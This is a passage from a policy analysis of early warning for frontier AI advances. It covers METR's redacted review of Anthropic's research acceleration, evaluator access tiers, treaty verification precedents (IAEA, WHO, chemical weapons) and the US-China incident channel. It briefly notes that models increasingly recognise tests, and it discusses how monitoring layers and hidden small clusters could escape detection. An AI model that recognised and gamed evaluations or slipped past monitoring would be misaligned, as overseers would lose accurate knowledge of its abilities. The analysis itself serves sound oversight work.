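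These redactions went much further than those in METR's earlier work with the company. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, there were five redactions, and METR thought none of the removed passages would have significantly improved the public's understanding. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, no redacted information was important to the conclusions except where METR said so.

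Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what is driving the speedup would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He also called the information commercially sensitive.

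The safety argument for redaction is serious because a leaked training method could spread easily. But the same redactions also serve Anthropic's commercial interest, so outsiders can't tell which reason led the company to its decision in a doubtful case. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in November, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Evidence of fast progress could attract investors and alarm regulators, so the company had more than one reason to care about what METR published.

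Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal for a question this important. Readers have to trust how METR weighed conflicting evidence, and its own team disagreed about how to do that. If the evidence had been a single decisive measurement, readers would only have had to trust METR to report the number correctly.

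Anthropic could have made more of the evidence public without revealing any method. For example, it could let METR publish what share of the redacted evidence pointed to a speedup above 1.5, or let a second evaluator see the same material and publish a separate estimate. The estimate would be more convincing if both evaluators independently arrived at 1.9, while results of 1.4 and 2.5 would show how much depends on judgement.

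McCandlish said on November 5 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its research pace in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for matching safeguards to risks. It is unclear whether that analysis has appeared. The analysis would be most useful if it explained how the company weighed the redacted evidence, since another headline estimate from the same data would add little.

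### Two risk reports and a factor of two

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are safe enough to use. METR's reviews of two of these reports show how much an outside reader's verdict depends on access to non-public information.

The February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion but not with the argument for it. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

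METR also thought the February report had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. By October that appeared to be happening. METR was told that Anthropic's research was advancing mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous work.

The February report relied heavily on internal evaluations, monitoring and the staff survey, none of which the public could see. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR said it had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but had not assessed whether the company was right to leave it out of the report. A reviewer who doesn't examine what a company leaves out may approve a public report that is accurate but misleading.

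By the August edition, METR could read both the public and private versions. Publicly, Anthropic described a considerable speedup from AI, though less than twofold. Its private central estimate was also just under two. The company thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but that an overall speedup above two was plausible. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

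KSL quotes METR as finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Both versions were cautious, but a reader told "not yet two" would probably imagine a comfortable margin, while one told "1.97, and possibly more" would start preparing.

Anthropic chose a factor of two as an early warning threshold, which 80,000 Hours describes as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. METR's finding that the July models may already have crossed the threshold therefore matters, even though METR also agreed that the risk from those models was low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' November assessment, writing that, by her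 reading of the company's policy, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

METR's method can't settle the question because the 95% interval around the November estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, while 1.97 and 2 differ by only about 1.5%. Anthropic would cross the threshold at 2 times its earlier pace if the threshold counts the whole speedup, but at 2.25 times if it counts only the speedup that AI causes and AI causes 80% of the total. Both values are well inside the interval.

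A reasonable rule would be for a company to act once independent evaluators think it is about as likely as not to have crossed such a threshold. An early warning threshold is supposed to leave time to prepare, and with an interval this wide, proof of a crossing might not come until the true figure was close to three. If the company instead acted as soon as nobody could rule out a crossing, the safeguards might come years too early. Under the as-likely-as-not rule, Anthropic should already be treating the threshold as crossed, or at least be showing that the planned safeguards are in place.

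METR's assessment was slow compared with the research. If Anthropic was working at 1.9 times its earlier pace, then during METR's 11 weeks in the company it made progress that would previously have taken about 21 weeks. METR published only a week after the work ended, so most of the delay came from gathering and interpreting evidence, and a tighter publication deadline would have saved little time.

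### Evaluators who stay

A permanent team could shorten that delay because it wouldn't have to start from nothing each time. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. McCandlish has said this programme is separate from the acceleration assessment, which began well before it.

Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for its evaluators.

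| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can challenge in public | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

The exclusion of model architecture could limit early warning. If the quarter-compute method from the earlier example were an architectural change, the embedded team might notice that a model had reached a high score with surprisingly little compute, but it couldn't examine the cause. The team could report that a compute threshold might be out of date, but it couldn't judge whether the saving would hold for larger models.

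The publication terms are better than those of the acceleration assessment, at least as written. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices, and it can require only narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. That puts some pressure on the company, but outsiders can't easily judge a dispute over a passage they can't see. In November, METR found it hard even to describe some redactions clearly without revealing the redacted information.

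Anthropic did not offer these terms at first. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. On October 14, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and the limits of access. Private interviews are especially useful for measuring research acceleration, since an employee may be reluctant to dispute a colleague's productivity figure while a manager is listening.

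"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of the programme in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

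Krell is right that six people can't check everything, but they can answer a well-chosen question without doing so. If all six worked on research acceleration, they could match the effort behind the November assessment in about five weeks. They could also update the estimate whenever a model finished training, which would take far less work than producing the first one. They would be overstretched if Anthropic or a government treated their presence as assurance about every risk.

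The evaluators' independence is a harder problem. Anthropic chooses them, though its criteria rule out anyone who holds its equity. Donations fund METR, and it accepts no pay for this work, so it has less reason to please Anthropic than a commercial auditor would. But it still needs access and tokens from developers, and a developer that disliked its findings could refuse to renew them. It is reassuring that METR was willing to publish that Anthropic had understated its acceleration, but a less established evaluator might hesitate to do the same.

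Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is in early talks to become an evaluator for Anthropic, but her point is sound. Nobody outside can repeat the November assessment, so a mistake in it could go unnoticed while the evidence stays secret.

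Companies also have some reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An organisation that holds several developers' secrets will be a more attractive target, and evaluators will need to spend more on security as their access grows.

### What reaches a government

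Anthropic connects its programme to September's voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Anthropic describes it, the signatories promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which is a weaker commitment than promising to send the findings to a government.

The White House task force's December 31 deadline for hiring external safety auditors doesn't settle how much an auditor must see. An external evaluator in Anthropic's first tier has a narrow assignment and can't publish without approval, so even an excellent one might add nothing to what officials know. METR's team sees much more, but METR doesn't accept payment, so it isn't hired in the usual sense. Anthropic is also working with Accenture's AI business, which would be closer to a hired auditor, but Anthropic says its partnerships other than METR's are at an early stage and carry more limited access.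 The task force would learn more if it judged each arrangement by what the auditor may examine and whom the auditor may tell.

Officials currently get most of their information from METR at the same time as the public. METR's president, Chris Painter, also submitted written testimony to the US Senate on September 30 about the attack on Hugging Face and wider risks from AI agents. METR's *Featured Research* page lists a partnership with the UK's AI Security Institute, technical assistance to the European AI Office and membership of a Californian task force on cybersecurity. Through these contacts, METR can explain its published findings and help officials understand what questions to ask, but they don't entitle it to share what Anthropic has redacted.

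Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep the information from other AI developers. That reason applies much less to governments than to the public, because regulators don't build competing models. To limit the risk of a leak, a few cleared officials could read the evidence in Anthropic's offices. The simplest change would be to add a clause to each evaluator's agreement that lets the evaluator show redacted evidence to a named authority in confidence. The clause would also require the evaluator to tell that authority when it believes Anthropic has crossed one of its own thresholds. Officials could also see the same evidence for themselves through government testing agreements and the proposed federal evaluators, but the clause could take effect without a new law.

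METR's table of withheld evidence shows officials which kinds of evidence mattered most and which of those Anthropic removed. The AI Office could use the table to write a precise request under Article 91 of the AI Act, although Anthropic might dispute whether that power covers models it hasn't released. US officials have no equivalent power, but they could ask Anthropic for a confidential briefing on the same items. If Anthropic refused, they would at least know which evidence it had declined to discuss.

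## How international secretariats check reports from states

METR could question Anthropic's staff because the company allowed it. An international secretariat would mostly deal with governments, which can pass on only what their companies have told them. It could therefore miss a capability advance if either the company or the government failed to report it. No AI agreement yet gives a secretariat the power to check what states report, but secretariats in the nuclear, health and chemical regimes have dealt with similar problems for decades.

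### Nuclear research without nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used to focus on nuclear material that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access in states that adopt it.

Under Article 2 of the Protocol, a state that funds, authorises or controls fuel-cycle research and development must give the IAEA a general description of the work and its location, even if the work uses no nuclear material. For private research of this kind, the state must only "make every reasonable effort" to report it, and only if it concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain kinds of waste. Article 18 excludes theoretical and basic scientific research, so a state need not declare a physicist's new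 theory of isotope separation.

States update these declarations by May 15 each year, covering the previous calendar year. If an AI agreement copied that schedule and a company confirmed the quarter-compute method from the earlier example on March 1, 2027, its government would have until May 15, 2028, to report it. That is 441 days, almost twice the 226 days before the EU's Model Report in the same example.

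Under Article 4, the IAEA may not "mechanistically or systematically" verify everything a state has declared. It looks for gaps and contradictions, and normally gives the state a chance to explain them before asking for a visit. If a question about a declared research site remains, inspectors can go there with 24 hours' notice, look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation and read relevant records. The state can protect commercial secrets during the visit. If it can't provide access, it must try to answer the question another way.

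As well as reading states' declarations, the IAEA systematically analyses published scientific literature, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), so it can ask about a laboratory that publishes work on enrichment but appears in no declaration. States also give it intelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) notes that the IAEA benefited from intelligence on Iran's undeclared enrichment, and that intelligence led it to require a special inspection in North Korea.

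An AI secretariat could copy much of this. It could have states declare research intended to reduce training compute, compare the declarations with published papers, and question the government before requesting a visit. But the visit would be much less useful, because enrichment leaves uranium particles that inspectors can wipe off a surface and analyse, whereas an AI company's offices look the same whether or not someone there has found a training method that uses less compute. Inspectors would have to read code and experiment records instead. Companies also do most frontier AI research, so the Protocol's weaker duty for private work would apply to most of the field.

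### Unofficial reports of disease

The World Health Organization (WHO) can look into a possible health emergency before the state reports it. Article 6 of the International Health Regulations requires a state to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international health emergency. Under Article 9, WHO can consider reports from other sources, such as doctors or the press, but it must consult the state and try to get verification before acting on them. Article 10 gives the state 24 hours to answer or acknowledge WHO's request and to provide the public health information it has.

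The first days of COVID-19 show how this works. The dates come mainly from WHO's published timeline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2019 | WHO's office in China finds a notice about viral pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO's monitoring system also picks up a report from ProMED, an online disease-alert service |
| January 1, 2020 | WHO asks the Chinese authorities for information |
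| January 2 | WHO repeats the request and offers help |
| January 3 | China reports 44 patients with pneumonia of unknown cause |
| January 5 | WHO informs all its member states and publishes its first notice |
| January 11 | Researchers in China publish the virus's genome |
| January 20–21 | A WHO team visits Wuhan for the first time |
| January 30 | WHO declares an international emergency |

WHO learned of the outbreak from an unofficial report and asked China about it the next day. China provided information two days later, although Article 10 allows only 24 hours. Five days after picking up the report, WHO had informed every member state.

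In January 2020, WHO could not check much of what it told other states about the Covid-19 outbreak in China. The International Health Regulations give it no right to enter a country, examine patients or collect samples. Its notice of January 5 relayed preliminary information from Chinese investigators, who had found no evidence of significant transmission between people. Chinese officials publicly confirmed such transmission on January 20. Chinese laboratories had also sequenced the virus some days before the genome became public. The report of 44 patients, even if correct, was far from complete, and WHO could do little except ask again. If a state refuses to collaborate, WHO can share what it knows with other states when the risk justifies it, which puts pressure on the state but doesn't produce the missing evidence.

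This is the easiest of the three models to adapt to AI, because a secretariat can ask questions without employing inspectors. Suppose a small open-weight model appears online and performs as well as one trained with four times the compute. The secretariat could ask the developer's government about it that day and expect a first reply within 24 hours. But the government might know nothing, since current laws don't require the company to report the method it used. A deadline for governments would achieve little unless they could get answers from companies just as quickly.

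Outbreaks are also harder to hide than training methods because diseases spread across borders. Thailand confirmed the first COVID-19 case outside China on January 13, 2020, and other countries soon had their own patients and samples. A company can use a secret training method for months without any evidence of it reaching another country.

The rule on sources would also need to change. Under Article 9, WHO makes the information it receives available to states and may keep the source confidential only when that is "duly justified". An engineer who reports an employer's training method needs confidentiality by default, particularly if the secretariat first contacts the engineer's own government.

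### Scientists and inspectors in the chemical weapons regime

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one group follows new science and another checks states' declarations. Article VIII provides for a Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts, who advise the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons on developments relevant to the treaty. The organisation's inspectors check what states have declared about particular chemicals and factories.

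This lets the scientists warn that a list of chemicals is out of date without accusing any country of cheating, and lets inspectors work without first settling a scientific dispute. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, an alert from the scientific panel must concern a particular model, so it can easily look like an accusation against the company that made the model.

An early report can fail under this arrangement, as happened with Novichok nerve agents. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet chemical weapons programme, publicly revealed this new class of agents in 1992. In its 2013 report for the treaty's third review conference, the Scientific Advisory Board wrote that it had too little information to comment on whether Novichoks existed. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok in Salisbury, England. States agreed to add Novichoks to the treaty's list in November 2019, and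 the change took effect in June 2020, about 28 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure.

The board's caution in 2013 was defensible, because it advised on science and couldn't search a state's laboratories. But nobody else resolved the question before the attack. An AI secretariat that divided work the same way would therefore need a rule for cases where its scientists can't confirm a serious report. The rule might require them to refer the report to staff who can question the state concerned.

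The Chemical Weapons Convention bans all toxic chemicals intended as weapons, so using Novichoks as weapons was illegal even before states added them to the convention's lists. Those lists determine which chemicals states must declare and inspectors routinely check. AI rules could likewise combine a broad definition of dangerous capability with a narrower compute threshold for routine reports. An outdated threshold would then weaken the checks without making a dangerous model legal.

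The convention also lets any member state that suspects another of cheating request a challenge inspection of any site in that state, which has no right to refuse. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Scher points out that no state has ever requested one. The procedure may still deter cheating, but nobody knows how well it would work in a dispute between powerful states.

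### How the draft AI treaty would find an advance

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the risk that AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues that draws on these precedents. The treaty goes far beyond early warning. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP.

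The proposed treaty would also restrict research that dramatically reduces the compute needed to train general-purpose AI, because such research would let developers get around the ban on large training runs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute required by a factor of 7.2. A treaty body could plan for steady progress but might get little warning of a jump like that. The quarter-compute method, which no current law requires anyone to report directly, would probably count as restricted research.

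A person who discovered such a method by accident could report it through a secure system set up by a national agency, which would share the report with the treaty's technical body. To find advances that nobody reports, the treaty provides for interviews with researchers, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so inspectors who read the training code might notice a new method when someone first tried to use it at scale.

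Scher adds that outside evaluators could test models for unexplained gains. If developers are supposed to have stopped increasing compute and improving their methods, a much higher score suggests that one of them hasn't. Such a score could only justify further investigation, because researchers can't reliably predict a model's abilities from the resources that went into it. Models are also getting better at recognising tests.

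The technical body would then assess the advance and decide whether to prohibit the research or allow it under monitoring. In urgent cases its director-general could change the thresholds immediately. For example, if an advance cut the compute needed to a quarter, the limit could drop from 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP that day. The change would lapse after 30 days unless approved by the treaty's Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China. By comparison, California's technology department can only recommend a new definition once a year.

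This speed is the design's best feature for early warning, but the treaty gives people and states several reasons not to report. The article that sets up the reporting system also requires penalties for restricted research and gives no immunity to someone who reports an accidental discovery. The technical body would also have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If an American researcher reported the details of the quarter-compute method, Chinese officials would get them too. That might be tolerable while both countries obeyed a ban on using the method, but without the ban, the report would give the advance to a competitor.

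Under the AI treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, a country that suspected another of breaking the rules could ask for an explanation within five days, half the maximum time under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It could also request a challenge inspection, but both the United States and China would have to approve. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Convention, which requires a large majority to stop one, but their treaty would let either superpower block an inspection on its own territory. That makes the treaty easier for both to accept, but leaves them heavily dependent on their own intelligence services to watch each other.

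| | How news of an advance arrives | When inspectors can visit | Main weakness for a new training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Additional Protocol | Yearly declarations, published research, states' intelligence | After 24 hours' notice, usually once the state has had a chance to explain | The method leaves no material to sample |
| International Health Regulations | States' notices and unofficial reports | Only if the state agrees | The government may not know the answer |
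| Chemical Weapons Convention | Scientific Advisory Board and states' declarations | During routine inspections, or on a challenge unless three-quarters of the council object | The board can't investigate a secret programme |
| Draft AI treaty | Reports of accidental discoveries, interviews, auditors, whistleblowers, code reviews | Within 24 hours of a challenge that both the US and China approve | Reports go to both rivals |

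### Why training runs leave traces and ideas may not

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the nuclear comparison is attractive because large training runs need large amounts of equipment. Each kind of dual-use equipment that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers. He proposes an international agency that would monitor whether states regulate frontier training properly and let only compliant states import the best chips. But he acknowledges that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across distant sites.

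The table below combines estimates by Scher and by Scher and colleagues of how easily governments could find clusters of different sizes. The power and compute figures assume that each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, as in the earlier data-centre example.

| Chips | Power | Operations in 90 days | How easily governments could find the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
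| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Easily |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | Probably easily |
| 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | Unclear |
| Under 100 | Under 150 kilowatts | Under 3.1 × 10²³ | May be quite difficult |
| 8 | 12 kilowatts | 2.5 × 10²² | Effectively undetectable |

The last row matters most for research. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers produced about half of those innovations with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. In 90 days, eight of these chips could run about 25 experiments of that size while using roughly as much power as a home electric-car charger.

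Researchers often have to test an idea at a larger scale before they trust it, which makes the later stages of research easier to detect. But if a company runs those tests in its ordinary data centre, the secretariat would learn about the method only by examining the code or talking to someone who knew about it.

Two studies from 2025 consider how states could check one another's AI work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, examines rules for large-scale computing. It divides the problem into checking that states use declared computing power as they claim and checking for undeclared use. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, considers how states could verify each of several possible agreements. The approaches complement each other because negotiators need to know both which promises they can check and which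 methods are available.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips and two kinds of monitoring device outside them. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The hardware could help inspectors check whether a model came from the training run its developer declared, but only inside known data centres. To find hidden data centres, states would depend much more on intelligence and people willing to talk.

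If each of the six layers independently missed a violation half the time, all of them would miss it only 1.6% of the time. If researchers tested an idea on eight unmonitored chips, the three hardware layers wouldn't detect it, and the other three would all miss it 12.5% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, because those three layers wouldn't be independent. For example, interviews and whistleblower programmes would both fail if only five people knew about a method and all of them were loyal to the project.

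Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence are probably the most effective ways to find covert projects. He sees secret data centres as the hardest problem for verification, especially if AI systems become good enough at research that a project needs computing power but not human experts.

It is also difficult for a state to prove that it is complying. Barnett points out that an honest state must be able to convince its rivals that it has no secret programme, which may mean letting them into military sites. A state can't prove that it has deleted a dangerous model, because the weights of a leading open model take up about one terabyte and a copy fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could confirm that chips were switched off, but not that nobody had kept a copy to run on other chips later.

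### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI, but not to submit to checks of this kind. In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, they announced a regular dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a separate channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House described a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese version was nearly identical but referred to AI.

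Neither government's statement mentioned capability advances in connection with the channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in November that the channel would let each country promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes the dialogue more broadly, as a way for the countries to notify each other of AI-related threats. A dangerous new ability could count as a threat, but a cheaper training method probably wouldn't. Neither government has published a duty to report either one.

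The channel is also unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that public statements didn't explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the November talks would cover how to grade risks, which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do if a country fails to report one. Agreement on those points would bring the channel closer to an incident reporting duty between states.

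Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. They announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on November 27. It is unclear whether that round happened or what it produced.

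Even a finished channel would need information that governments don't reliably receive. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. China's government has broad authority over its companies but divides AI oversight among several agencies. The main US testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the UK's AI Security Institute. An American official with a direct line to Beijing might therefore have little to report and limited means of checking it.

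Incidents are a sensible place to start because both countries can gain from reporting them. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would want to convince Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would do that now. But a country has an incentive to hide a capability advance. If an American company found the quarter-compute method, Washington could lose part of its lead by telling Beijing.

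The dialogue has more room for early warnings about advances than the channel does. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, argues that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Officials could compare how often they retest models and how they decide that a compute threshold is out of date, without revealing any company's results. Each country could then detect more advances at home, though it would still have to trust the other to act on its own findings.
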